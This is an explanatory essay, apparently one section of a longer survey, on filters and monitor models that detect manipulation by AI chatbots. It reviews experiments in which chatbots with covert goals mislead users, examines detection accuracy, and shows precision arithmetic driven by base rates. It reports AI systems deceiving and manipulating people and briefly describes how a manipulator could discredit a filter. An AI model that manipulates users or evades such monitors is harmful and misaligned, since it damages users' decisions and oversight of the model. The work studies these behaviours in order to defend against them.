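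Misleading statements are harder to identify than false ones. Two researchers who labelled a sample of the conversations agreed least about misleading statements, scoring 0.36 for agreement, compared with 0.48 to 0.86 for the other categories. A filter can check a false statement against a reliable source, but to recognise a misleading one it has to work out what the listener will infer, what the speaker has left out and what the right conclusion would be. For example, "this pill doubles your risk of a blood clot" may be accurate if the risk rises from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, but it can mislead a reader who doesn't know how small the original risk is. The researchers disagreed even though every question had a known correct answer, which a filter reading an ordinary conversation often wouldn't have.

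Checking facts would still have worked fairly well in these experiments, because only 51 of the 3,563 conversations contained a misleading statement without a false one. That could easily change if a filter penalized false statements. The persuaders had no such filter to avoid, and they already made misleading statements often. When it defended a wrong answer, GPT-5 made misleading statements in 84 percent of conversations, compared with 66 percent for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

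### Inferring a hidden goal

A filter could look for a hidden goal and ignore technique. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) cites an experiment by Sahand Sabour and colleagues in which AI systems with a covert objective shifted people towards harmful choices. The covert objective alone was nearly as effective as explicit psychological strategies. If this holds more widely, a filter that looks only for techniques could miss much of the harm.

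The hard part of classifying persuasion is identifying the goal behind a message. Judges in the CogManip test could read both the reasoning each model wrote before its reply and the reply. A filter on the user's phone would have only the reply. The chatbot's provider would also have the reasoning and the operator's instructions. Those instructions can be informative, since Yue and colleagues found that one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, changed its tactics considerably depending on whether its hidden instructions were harmful or benign.

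Instructions that don't mention manipulation can still lead to it. Contro and colleagues told some chatbots only to be persuasive, and annotators judged 75 percent of the resulting conversations manipulative. The figure was 84 percent when the instructions named a manipulative tactic and 10 percent when they asked the chatbot to be helpful. An auditor who searched the instructions for the word "manipulate" would have missed the chatbots told only to be persuasive.

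Users are poorly placed to tell a filter whether bad advice is deceptive or mistaken. In one of the experiments by Jones and colleagues, some people had an AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer four times in a row, and they learned the correct answer each time. They noticed that the adviser was often wrong, but on a seven-point scale they rated honest error (5.7) and deliberate instruction to mislead (5.9) as almost equally likely explanations. The adviser had in fact been instructed to mislead them. A filter trained on users' reports would probably also confuse incompetence with deceit.

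A hidden goal can also be harmless. Shen and colleagues gave some chatbots hidden aims meant to benefit the user. A chatbot that quietly steers a lonely user towards their friends has a hidden goal, and so does one that encourages them to stay online. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account would count steering the user towards friends as manipulation if the chatbot exploited the user's weaknesses. Many users might not want a filter to block such steering, but others would object to any they hadn't agreed to. The filter's designer could avoid deciding for everyone by showing users the suspected goal and letting them choose whether to block it.

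### Manipulation spread over many turns

Email filters mostly score one message at a time. This works badly for a conversation, because some tactics depend on the relationship between messages. In what Contro and colleagues call reciprocity pressure, the chatbot does the user a small favour and later makes a request, so that the user feels obliged to agree. A filter that scored the favour and the request separately would flag neither, because each is harmless by itself.

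Weak evidence can also accumulate. Suppose a manipulative chatbot is twice as likely as an honest one to send a particular message. One such message would hardly justify a warning, but a manipulative chatbot would be 1,024 times as likely to send ten of them, if each is independent evidence. A filter that compared each message separately with a fixed threshold would let all ten through. In practice the messages aren't independent, because a chatbot that is merely enthusiastic will sound enthusiastic every time. Multiplying the evidence would therefore make a filter overestimate the chance of manipulation.

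Remembering the conversation is not enough for a filter to recognize manipulation. The classifiers in the ChatbotManip study read whole conversations, yet Gemini's F1 on reciprocity pressure was only 0.51. Those conversations were also short, and the CogManip test allowed only four turns, whereas someone may talk to a companion app every evening for months. Over that time, the user's beliefs shift too. If a chatbot starts in January and gradually persuades someone that their sister is unreliable, then by March its advice not to phone her may look like a reasonable response to what the user has said. To notice the change, a filter would have to compare the March conversations with those from January.

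A filter that watched the user's side of the conversation for signs of a changed mind might miss the change. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes simulations in which AI agents tried to persuade other AI agents, and the targets rarely stated the changes of opinion that separate tests detected in them. People may be more open about such changes, but someone who is slowly changing their mind doesn't necessarily say so.

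### Judging the effect on one reader

Shen and colleagues tested whether detecting manipulation predicts how much people's beliefs change. They had 1,035 people in the US and UK discuss an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, with GPT-4o. Some of the chatbots had a hidden goal and used manipulative tactics. Before and after the conversation, participants rated how much they agreed with a related statement on a scale from 0 to 100.

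The researchers then applied detection methods from four earlier projects to the transcripts. Scores for deception, manipulation and unethical tactics had almost no correlation (between −0.05 and 0.04) with how far people's beliefs moved. The only significant correlation, just 0.14, was for a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was.

This contrasts with the CogManip test, where average manipulation scores had a correlation of −0.89 with users' resistance. But GPT-4o played all of those users and judged the conversations. Averaging over 200 conversations at a time also removes most of the variation between individuals. The study with real people is much better evidence of how a filter would perform for one user.

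Language models did better when Shen and colleagues asked them to predict the change directly. Four models read each conversation and the person's initial rating, and their predictions correlated with the actual changes at 0.38 to 0.46. Their skill was real but modest, since GPT-4o's typical error was about 20 points, and predicting the average change for everyone would have given an error of about 22. The study measured the change right after the conversation, so it can't show whether the change lasted.

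Even a perfect prediction of belief change wouldn't identify manipulation, because good arguments change minds too. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, for both AI and human persuaders. An unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims per conversation, and a restricted version about 12. A filter that flagged large changes of belief would therefore often flag the most informative conversations. But few people could check 37 claims during a chat, so a flood of claims could also bypass someone's judgement.

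An effect-based filter would have to compare the user's new belief with what they would have concluded on reflection, though whether anyone could know this is disputed. For the recall message, it would need to know whether the patient takes the tablets, what their doctor has told them, whether they can easily reach a pharmacist, and what they believed before the message and how firmly. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, an AI adviser arguing for a wrong answer would be expected to persuade 82 percent of people who were 50 percent confident in the right answer, and 60 percent of those who were 90 percent confident in it.

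General facts about a person seem to be less useful. When Shen and colleagues gave the models each participant's demographics and personality scores, only one of the four models improved noticeably. A filter may therefore not need a full psychological profile, which is slightly better for privacy. But a record of what someone believes, how sure they are and which arguments have persuaded them before would still be very sensitive, and a manipulator could use it against them.

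A simpler filter could use the researchers' method. Before a long conversation about an investment or an election, it could ask the user to rate their view from 0 to 100, keep the answer on their device and ask again afterwards. If the rating had moved from 30 to 80, the filter could show the user both numbers and the main claims made in between. It wouldn't need to decide whether the change was justified, because the user could judge that.

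## Experiments that gave people a filter

Once a filter has classified a message as manipulative, it has to do something about it. Suppose a shop's AI writes "this offer ends tonight", and the filter finds that the shop announced the same deadline last week. It has several options:

- **Block the message.** The shopper avoids the pressure but never hears about the discount, and will probably not notice if the filter was wrong.
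- **Rewrite it.** The filter could delete the deadline and pass on the price. The shopper would then be reading something the shop didn't write.
- **Delay it, or move it down a feed.** A false deadline has no force if the message arrives tomorrow. But if the deadline was real, the shopper has missed the offer.
- **Label it.** A short tag such as "Sponsored" or "AI-generated" leaves the shopper to work out what it means for this offer.
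- **Warn the shopper.** A warning can explain the problem and suggest a response, for example "The shop set the same deadline last week, so check the price again tomorrow."

Browser extensions can already do some of this on social media. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide for researchers, describes extensions that move posts up or down a feed or edit their text. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports an experiment in which an extension moved hostile political posts down people's real X feeds, which changed how they felt about the opposing party. The extension selected posts for hostility, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about manipulation by AI. Experiments that exposed people to a manipulative AI have mostly tested labels and warnings, which leave the final decision to the reader.

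### Tests of the detector alone

Research on blocking has mostly measured whether software can detect the messages. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (2026) simulates a contest between advertisers and software that blocks adverts in AI-written search answers. The researchers trained classifiers on a public collection of such answers, then rewrote 1,904 adverts in other styles, as an advertiser trying to evade the blocker might. Covert adverts were harder to detect than overt ones.

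*Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues, 2025) describes SHIELD, a monitor model for companion chatbots. It reads the user's message and the chatbot's reply, and adds a warning if the reply encourages unhealthy attachment, isolates the user from other people or uses guilt to prolong the conversation, among other things. The researchers sent 100 test prompts to each of five chatbots, and a psychotherapist on the team judged 64 of the 498 resulting conversations inappropriate. SHIELD flagged 38 of the 64 (59 percent). It also flagged 22 of the 433 appropriate conversations it checked (5 percent), so more than a third of its warnings were mistaken.

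Its instructions made a large difference. A version that named the problems without defining them raised about half as many false alarms but caught only 30 percent of the inappropriate conversations. Llama Guard 4, a general safety filter, caught none, presumably because its makers built it to find more overt harms.

Ben-Zion and colleagues report that SHIELD reduced inappropriate content by 50 to 79 percent, depending on the chatbot. This is misleading because they counted every flagged reply as removed, while a real user would still read the reply next to a warning. The figure is a detection rate, and it would equal the reduction in harm only if every warning worked perfectly. The test involved no users, so it did not measure whether the warnings worked.

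### Private advice during a decision

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) describes probably the most informative experiment so far, because it measured both how well a filter protects people and how much it interferes with honest advice. Each of the 120 people recruited online discussed four decisions with an AI, which was honest in two of the conversations and an "adversary" with a hidden goal in the other two.

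Some participants also had a "warden", a monitor model that could send them private advice after each of the AI's messages. It couldn't block or change anything, and it had no access to the AI's private reasoning. Its instructions were to warn about clear tactics such as false urgency or guilt, pressure that grew after the person resisted, and attempts to bypass normal procedures, and to stay silent if its concerns were speculative or it had nothing new to add. Each warning contained two or three sentences and one concrete action.

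People made the choice the adversary wanted 65.4 percent of the time without a warden and 30.4 percent of the time with one. The experiment had no group that decided without an AI, so some of these people might have made the same choice anyway. But that should apply equally to both groups, so it doesn't undermine the difference between them.

| Decision | Adversary's hidden goal | Fall in adversary's success with a warden | What the warden did to honest advice |
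|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a fund | Sell a worse fund with a high broker's fee | 45 points | Made some people too worried about the worst case |
| Giving a coding assistant access to files | Get access to the whole home folder | 39 points | Led people to offer narrower access |
| Choosing a strategy to pitch to the board | Push the riskier and probably worse option | 38 points | Moved people towards the better option |
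| Hiring | Get the weaker candidate hired | 19 points (not statistically significant) | Treated normal discussion of trade-offs as steering |

Each of these comparisons has only about 30 conversations per group, so the differences between the four decisions are uncertain, but the evidence for the overall effect is much stronger.

Warnings about the honest AI reduced the share of people who made the right choice by 8.6 points on average. The harm was clearest in hiring and investment. In one false alarm, the warden warned a participant that the consultant was "introducing new doubts about your chosen candidate" to overturn their decision. An honest consultant should raise such doubts when someone has picked the weaker candidate. To distinguish this from a dishonest consultant's attempt to turn someone against the stronger candidate, a monitor model must also compare the candidates. In the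 investment task, the warden treated the honest AI's focus on the best average return as possible manipulation.

The false alarms about file access were less harmful. People who were warned usually offered to upload the specific file or paste in the text, which was slightly less convenient but safer. This suggests that a warning does less harm when the user has an easy alternative to refusing.

#### Simulations with weaker and stronger monitors

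Wachowiak and colleagues also built COAX-Bench, a set of 14 scenarios in which language models take the place of the people. They used it to test how capable a warden needs to be. In each of seven model families, the strongest model played the adversary and the weakest played its target. Even a warden as weak as the target provided most of the reduction in the adversary's success rate, which fell from 34.7 percent of conversations without a warden to 13.5 percent with a weak one. The rate was 12.8 percent with a medium warden and 10.8 percent with one as strong as the adversary.

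These numbers are a poor estimate of the effect on people, because the simulated targets followed the warden's advice much more closely than people did. They were also more easily dissuaded from agreeing to honest requests, which succeeded 14.8 points less often with a warden. The simulations are more useful for comparing designs. For example, the adversary's success rate was 23 points lower when the warden could explain its concern than when it could send only a fixed notice of risk. Telling the targets in advance to be sceptical also worked fairly well, although several wardens worked better.

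In the simulations, the warden rated each warning as medium or high risk. Conversations with an adversary produced more than twice as many high-risk warnings as honest conversations did, but fewer medium-risk ones. Showing users only the high-risk warnings would therefore probably cause far fewer false alarms, although it would also remove some correct warnings.

### Naming the tactic and the hidden goal

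In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) gave people much more information about the manipulation. Their experiment builds on the one by Shen and colleagues, in which chatbots with hidden goals gave advice on everyday questions. This time, 488 people in the US talked to an AI that always had a harmful goal. For example, it might push someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

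About half of them used an interface called DISARM. After the AI's third reply, they saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, followed by a short tutorial. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply labeled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking the reply highlighted the relevant phrase and showed the name of the tactic, how it might be affecting the reader and the hidden goal behind it. A summary in the corner kept a running count. An earlier version had a detailed panel that was always open, but people in a pilot study found it overwhelming and rarely used it.

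Participants rated a belief related to their topic from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. On average, their ratings moved 15.3 points towards the AI's goal without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78 percent. People who used DISARM also rated the AI as much less ethical and reliable, but their intention to follow its advice fell by less. Confidence in the belief rose by about 11 points in both groups, so the warnings didn't reduce it.

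This is a large effect, but DISARM took its tags directly from the plan the AI made before writing each reply, and a real filter would rarely have that plan. The 78 percent is therefore an estimate of what nearly perfect detection could achieve.

Smith and colleagues tried to detect the tactics from the text but gave up. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, with scores between 0.35 and 0.49. A language model's labels barely agreed with theirs, with scores between 0.01 and 0.11.

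The other serious limitation is that nobody in the experiment talked to an honest AI. A notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, followed by a tutorial on manipulation, might make people reject good advice too. The warden experiment showed an effect of this kind, and DISARM's could easily be larger because its notice is so prominent.

The researchers also sorted the 1,927 messages that people sent while using DISARM. People showed no resistance in 40.5 percent of them. They disputed the content of the advice in 28.4 percent, but challenged the AI's motives in only 4.6 percent, even though the interface had shown them those motives. People who resisted less tended to change their beliefs more. But the correlation was weak (0.28), and some people may have argued more because they were already hard to persuade.

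### The timing of warnings

A filter can also prepare people before a conversation starts. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) compared advance briefings with warnings during the conversation. The 150 participants, all in the US, used an AI to plan a week in Paris and then to research a work presentation. The researchers had scripted manipulation into ten of the AI's 28 replies. In those ten, the AI flattered the user, favoured a brand, claimed to have human feelings or memories, brought up topics the user hadn't asked about, or suggested something harmful.

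The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 30. One group had no help. Two groups read a briefing on the five tactics beforehand, and one of these also practised writing a manipulative message. For the last two groups, an animated dog beside the chat barked whenever a classifier flagged a reply. It named the suspected tactic and asked a question about what the AI had just written. One group could dismiss the warning, while the other had to type an answer before continuing.

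Without help, people followed the AI in 71.7 percent of the choices it tried to steer. Warnings that people could dismiss lowered this to 53.7 percent, the only statistically significant improvement. The rate was 63.0 percent when people had to type an answer, and about 60 percent after either briefing. In a choice between two real hotels, the AI promoted the one with the lower rating and higher price. Half of the people without help chose it, compared with 13 percent of those who got warnings they could dismiss.

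The researchers had predicted that warnings with a required answer would work best, because in some earlier experiments, forcing people to stop and think made them less likely to accept bad AI advice. They suggest that typing an answer may use up attention people need to judge the message. But with only 30 people per group, the difference between the two types of warning could easily be due to chance. The experiment gives designers no reason to require an answer, but it doesn't show that doing so is harmful. The briefings may also have helped a little.

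#### Resisting without noticing

Participants could flag any reply they thought was manipulative, but 80 percent never flagged any of the ten scripted replies. No version of the filter significantly increased flagging, the researchers' planned main outcome. The group that resisted best reported no more awareness of manipulation afterwards than the group without help. A filter that depended on user reports, as spam filters partly do, would have learned very little from these participants.

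The classifier agreed with the script 92 percent of the time when the researchers selected it from nine candidates, but only about 80 percent of the time in the experiment. In the group with dismissible warnings, it missed an average of 1.3 of the ten scripted manipulations and flagged 4.1 of the other 18 replies. The warnings helped even though roughly a third of them were false alarms. But more than a third of the AI's replies were manipulative, probably a much higher rate than most people encounter, so a larger share of the warnings would be false alarms in ordinary use.

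Some of the improvement may also have been unnecessary caution. When the AI paid someone a compliment and then made a reasonable suggestion, the researchers counted accepting the suggestion as following the AI's manipulation. People accepted it 77 percent of the time, and it isn't clear that this was a mistake. The hotel result is more convincing because one option was plainly worse.

### Labels on sponsored products

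*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* tested a much simpler measure, the kind of disclosure that online shops already use. Regular e-book readers in the US chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500 titles, expecting to receive it. The researchers had randomly designated one in five books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick one about 20 percent of the time.

When people used an ordinary search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4 percent chose one. When a chatbot only showed sponsored books first, 26.8 percent did. But when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61.2 percent did.

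Another group got the same persuasion, but with a warning at the start that the chatbot would promote some products and a "Sponsored" label beside each one. In this group, 55.5 percent chose a sponsored book, which was not significantly different, statistically, from the group without the warning and labels. With about 400 people in each group, the results rule out a large benefit but are compatible with a reduction of around 10 percentage points.

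The labels roughly doubled people's average score for identifying promoted books, from 17.9 to 35.1 percent, though this is still low for books that carried a visible label. Noticing more promotion didn't make people much more resistant to it, and Watchdog's dismissible warnings increased resistance without helping people notice more. So asking people whether they spotted the manipulation is a poor way to measure whether a filter works.

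The researchers think people may have read the label as a fact about the book without applying it to what the chatbot was telling them. A later part of the experiment supports this. Participants could exchange their book for a dollar, and got a second chance to do so after the researchers explained the promotion. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points both with and without labels. If people had already learned what mattered from the labels, the explanation should have changed fewer minds in the labelled group.

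The labels may also have been in the wrong place. They marked the sponsored books, but the chatbot's most effective tactics seemed to be adding caveats to the other books and describing them in a perfunctory way. Readers couldn't tell from the labels that the chatbot had undersold the alternatives. The chatbot also sometimes presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

### Why specific warnings may work better than labels

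| Filter | What people received | Result without it | Result with it | Source of the detection | Tested with an honest AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warden | An explanation and a suggested action | 65.4% chose as the AI wanted | 30.4% | A weaker AI model reading the conversation | Yes |
| DISARM | The tactic, how it works and the hidden goal | Beliefs moved 15.3 points | 3.3 points | The manipulative AI's own plan | No |
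| AI Watchdog, dismissible warnings | The suspected tactic and a question | 71.7% of steered choices followed the AI | 53.7% | A classifier reading each reply | No |
| "Sponsored" label | A tag and a general warning at the start | 61.2% chose a sponsored book | 55.5% | The researchers' own list | No |

The tasks and outcomes differ too much for an exact ranking, but the three filters that commented on particular replies all had clear effects, and the "Sponsored" label did not. The most natural explanation is that a specific warning leaves the reader less to work out. To use the label, the reader has to infer that the chatbot is biased, work out which of its statements are affected and decide how much to discount them. The warden could tell someone to keep to the calculation they had already made. The simulations in which full explanations beat a fixed notice also suggest this, although the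 readers there were language models.

Timing is unlikely to be the main reason, because the labels were also visible while people were choosing. The tasks could explain more of the difference. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so they were on average as good as the others. Someone who ignored the label therefore lost little or nothing. In the warden experiment, the adversary's goal was always worse for the person or less safe. People may ignore a label when the recommended book looks interesting, but act on one when the recommended hotel is overpriced.

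This would be fairly easy to settle. Researchers could give similar shoppers the same persuasive chatbot and randomly show each of them a label, a fixed warning or specific advice. Some of the promoted products should be clearly worse than the alternatives. The experiment should also include an honest chatbot, because specific advice that is wrong probably does more damage than a wrong label, since it comes with a plausible argument while a mistaken "Sponsored" tag is easy to ignore.

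### Conditions that nobody has tested

All of these experiments were short. The longest conversations were in the Watchdog study, which took 30 to 40 minutes in total. None of the experiments shows whether a filter would still work after months with a companion chatbot, or whether beliefs that a warning protected in one conversation would survive the next.

Warnings may also become less effective with repetition. The Watchdog classifier's correct and false alerts would together have made the dog bark an average of about 13 times per participant. That might be tolerable in a paid study, but someone who heard it every day would probably start to ignore it or switch it off. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research showing that people tune out repeated security warnings, and that changing a warning's appearance can slow this. The warden's rule of commenting only when it can add something new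 might help more.

The stakes were also low. The book was the only thing participants expected to keep, and the funds and job candidates were fictional. Real money might make people more careful, so they would resist better without a filter and gain less from having one. But it also gives a manipulator more to exploit. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), which describes an experiment with a scam caller posing as a prosecutor, points out that a victim's psychological state changes during the conversation. *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment* (2025) notes that victims may transfer money during the call. Someone who believes they are about to be arrested may not stop to read two or three sentences of advice.

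None of the manipulators was trying to defeat the filter. In the warden study, the adversary's instructions didn't mention a warden, and the researchers didn't train the adversary against one. The closest evidence comes from the book experiment, in which the researchers told one group's chatbot to hide its intentions. The score for identifying promoted books fell from 17.9 to 9.5 percent, while 40.7 percent of people still chose a sponsored book. Hiding its intentions made the chatbot considerably less persuasive, but it remained far more persuasive than a search engine. A manipulator that knew about the filter could also attack it directly, for example by telling the user that their security software always raises false alarms about investment advice.

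Finally, participants couldn't behave quite as they would at home. They hadn't chosen to install the filter, and DISARM's users had to send at least seven messages even if they wanted to leave. For many users the best response to a warning would be to close the chat, which the experiment didn't allow. Smith and colleagues worry that a filter could become a "protective honeypot" that reassures people it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative AI.

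## The cost of false positives

Participants in the warden study faced an adversary in half of their conversations, and DISARM's users faced one in all of them. Manipulation is probably much rarer in ordinary use, so a larger share of a filter's warnings would be false alarms.

### How many warnings would be correct

The base rate largely determines a filter's precision, the share of its flags that are correct:

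$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)f}$$

Here $\pi$ is the base rate, $s$ is the detection rate (the share of manipulative messages that the filter flags) and $f$ is the false positive rate (the share of harmless messages that it flags). The formula also applies to whole conversations.

Suppose a filter detects 90 percent of manipulative conversations and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones. If 1 percent of conversations are manipulative, then out of 10,000 conversations it flags 90 of the 100 manipulative ones and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of its 585 warnings, or about 15 percent, are correct. If only 0.1 percent of conversations are manipulative, it flags 9 manipulative conversations and about 500 harmless ones, so fewer than 2 percent of its warnings are correct.

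Catching more manipulation barely improves precision. At a base rate of 1 percent, a filter that caught all 100 manipulative conversations would still have a precision of 17 percent. To reach 90 percent precision, the original filter could wrongly flag only about 10 of the 9,900 harmless conversations, a false positive rate of roughly 0.1 percent.

Detectors seem to fall far short of that. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested language models as detectors on answers that other models had written, some with a hidden agenda such as promoting a product or frightening the user. When the detectors weren't told which kind of agenda to look for, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 10 percent of the clean answers and missed 27 percent of those with an agenda. At a base rate of 1 percent, its precision would be about 7 percent. An older model, o3, missed 52 percent but wrongly flagged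 only 3 percent, so its precision would be twice as high. The best current models might do better, although GPT-5.4 was no clear improvement on GPT-4.1. The test was also fairly easy, since the agendas were overt and each conversation had only one turn.

A similar problem arises in checking academic citations. *HALLMARK* (2026) estimates that if 2 percent of citations were faulty, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flagged would be false alarms. It also points out that the base rate doesn't affect which tool ranks best. A laboratory test in which many messages are manipulative can therefore identify the best filter, but it can't show that the filter is good enough to use.

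A filter's false positive rate also depends on whether it is measured per message or per conversation. A filter that wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless replies would raise at least one false alarm in 64 percent of harmless conversations with 20 replies, if its errors were independent.

### When a warden does more good than harm

Low precision doesn't make a filter useless, because one correct warning may be worth many false alarms. In the warden experiment, the adversary's success fell by 35.0 percentage points, and good decisions with an honest AI fell by 8.6 points. Wachowiak and colleagues did not calculate how common adversaries must be for the benefit to exceed the harm, but their two results are enough for a rough estimate:

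$$\pi^* = \frac{L}{L + wG}$$

$G$ is the gain against adversaries (35.0), $L$ is the loss with honest assistants (8.6), and $w$ is how many times worse a manipulated decision is than a good decision lost to a false alarm. If the two are equally bad, the warden breaks even when about 20 percent of conversations are adversarial. If a manipulated decision is ten times as bad, the break-even point falls to about 2.4 percent.

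The calculation assumes that the gain and the loss stay the same at any base rate. That may be wrong, because people who rarely meet an adversary might learn to ignore the warden, which would shrink both. It also assumes that the four tasks represent real decisions and that reading the warnings takes no time or effort. Finally, it treats every loss of a good decision as equally bad, but in the file-access task the loss was often a slightly less convenient way of sharing a file.

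The 8.6-point loss is also uncertain because it comes from only about 120 honest conversations in each group. If the true loss were half as large, the first break-even point would be 11 percent, and if it were twice as large, 33 percent. In the simulations, the gain was 22.3 points and the loss was 14.8, so the warden would break even if about 40 percent of conversations involved adversaries. However, the simulated users were more obedient than people.

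### How common manipulation is

Nobody has published a good estimate of how often chatbots manipulate people in ordinary use. The closest evidence is in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used language models to rate 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. The ratings measured "disempowerment potential", meaning whether a conversation could distort someone's beliefs or lead them to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI.

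The most common severe form was potential distortion of beliefs, for example when Claude confirmed a delusion. It appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. The rate of moderate or severe potential of any kind ranged from under 1 percent in conversations about software development to about 8 percent in those about relationships and lifestyle.

These figures include much that isn't manipulation. Claude most often risked distorting beliefs by agreeing too readily with what users already thought, and people can give up their own judgement without any pressure from the AI. The figures could also be too low, because the researchers rated each conversation separately and would have missed influence spread over several. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, Claude's developer. Other companies' chatbots may behave differently.

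The same base-rate problem also makes very low rates hard to measure. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that when content is rare, the labelling model's false positives affect the estimate more than the cases it misses. If a model wrongly labelled one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two thirds of the 0.076 percent. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95 percent of their model's ratings were within one severity level of a person's, which isn't precise enough to rule this out. Researchers can correct for the error if they measure the false positive rate on a sample that people have checked.

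Other studies report much higher rates, but under conditions that make manipulation more likely:

- Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, gave Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal in conversations about public policy. It used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 8.8 percent of its replies, and in 30.3 percent when its instructions told it to use them. If one chatbot in a hundred had a covert goal and the rest never used these tactics, the first figure would imply a base rate of about 0.09 percent of replies.
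- *DarkBench* (2025) found manipulative or otherwise unwanted design patterns in 48 percent of responses from 14 models. The models are old, and the researchers used benchmark questions instead of ordinary requests.
- *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* found manipulation in 37.4 percent of five apps' replies to a goodbye, though a language model played the users. This is probably a reasonable estimate for that one moment in those apps, but not for the rest of the conversation.

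The best guess is therefore a base rate of roughly 0.1 percent or less for severe cases in mainstream chatbots, and perhaps a few percent for milder problems in personal conversations. The table shows the results of using the filter from the first example, which has a 90 percent detection rate and a 5 percent false positive rate, in some of these settings.

| Setting | What the researchers counted | Share | Filter's precision |
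|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai, all topics | Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 1% |
| Claude.ai, software development | Moderate or severe disempowerment potential | Under 1% | Under 15% |
| Claude.ai, health and wellness | Moderate or severe disempowerment potential | About 5% | 49% |
| Claude.ai, relationships and lifestyle | Moderate or severe disempowerment potential | About 8% | 61% |
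| Replies to a goodbye in five companion apps | Emotional manipulation | 37.4% | 91% |

The filter might be less accurate in personal conversations, where sympathy and flattery can be hard to tell apart. Even so, a filter that is almost useless when applied to all chatbot conversations could be fairly good when applied to only a few of them.

If 0.076 percent of conversations were adversarial, the warden would break even only if a manipulated decision were about 320 times as bad as a good decision lost to a false alarm. At 8 percent, a manipulated decision would only have to be about three times as bad.

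AI companies could better estimate how often their models' outputs are manipulative, which would help anyone designing a filter. OpenAI already uses the distribution of real conversations to make a similar estimate of how often its models' outputs break its harassment policy.

### What a mistake costs

The harm from a false positive depends on what the filter does with the message. If it adds a mistaken warning to the true message about recalled blood pressure tablets, the patient can still ring their pharmacy and find out that the recall is real. If it blocks the message, the patient may keep taking the wrong drug and never learn that anyone tried to reach them. The filter's designer may never learn of the mistake either, because people rarely complain about a blocked message if they don't know it was sent.

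Mistaken warnings can do harm, partly because people tend to believe them. Participants in the warden study rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5 on average, despite its false alarms. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment on live fact-checking in which faulty monitors steered people away from accurate information.

#### Warning fatigue

Frequent false alarms can also make people ignore correct warnings. The classifier in the Watchdog experiment raised about 4.1 alerts per 18 replies that the researchers had scripted as harmless. At that rate, someone who received 30 harmless replies a day would get about seven false alarms. If one reply in a hundred were manipulative, only about 4 percent of the alerts would be correct. (The true figures may be slightly better, because human coders found manipulation in 2 percent of the supposedly harmless replies.)

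No study has measured warning fatigue with a cognitive firewall, but there is good evidence from other software. In 2006 Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed research on hospital prescribing systems and found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug safety alerts. In 2013 Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt reported more hopeful results for web browsers. Users clicked past fewer than a quarter of warnings about malware and phishing, but 70 percent of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, which often appear because of a harmless mistake by a website's owner. Users clicked past only 33 percent of similar warnings in Firefox, so a warning's design probably matters as well as its accuracy.

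People's response to a warning also depends on when it appears. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a brain-imaging study in which people often disregarded warnings that interrupted another task, but disregarded far fewer when the same warnings came at a quieter moment. A filter could, for example, wait until the user has finished typing, as long as it shows the warning before the user makes the decision.

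Users may see correct warnings as false alarms. Sharma and colleagues found that people gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Someone who enjoys a chatbot's agreement may not want a filter to flag it.

#### Distrust of honest AI

Warnings could also make people distrust AI systems that deserve their trust. In the DISARM experiment, trust in AI assistants generally fell in both groups after people had talked to a manipulative one and learned of its goal. The belief that AI assistants have users' best interests in mind fell further among people who had seen the warnings. Smith and colleagues included no honest AI, so it isn't clear whether those people would have rejected good advice or had simply become more realistic.

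Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a more reassuring result from misinformation research, an analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people. It found that teaching people about manipulation in advance improved their judgement without making them distrust everything. But those lessons were about manipulation in general, so the result may not apply to a filter that wrongly flags a particular honest source.

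### Ways to reduce the cost

#### An "unsure" tier

A filter could reserve its strong warnings for clear cases and mark the rest as "unsure", as SpamBayes does with email. Suppose the filter from the first example gave strong warnings about 50 percent of manipulative conversations and only 0.1 percent of harmless ones. At a base rate of 1 percent, about 83 percent of the strong warnings would be correct. The filter would mark another 40 percent of the manipulative conversations as "unsure", but only about 8 percent of all the conversations with that label would be manipulative.

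People would probably learn to take the strong warnings seriously, but they might ignore the "unsure" label. In the warden simulations, medium-risk warnings were more common with honest assistants than with adversaries, so a user who saw one should have become slightly less suspicious. Designers should check that their middle tier is informative before they show it to anyone.

#### Quarantine and review

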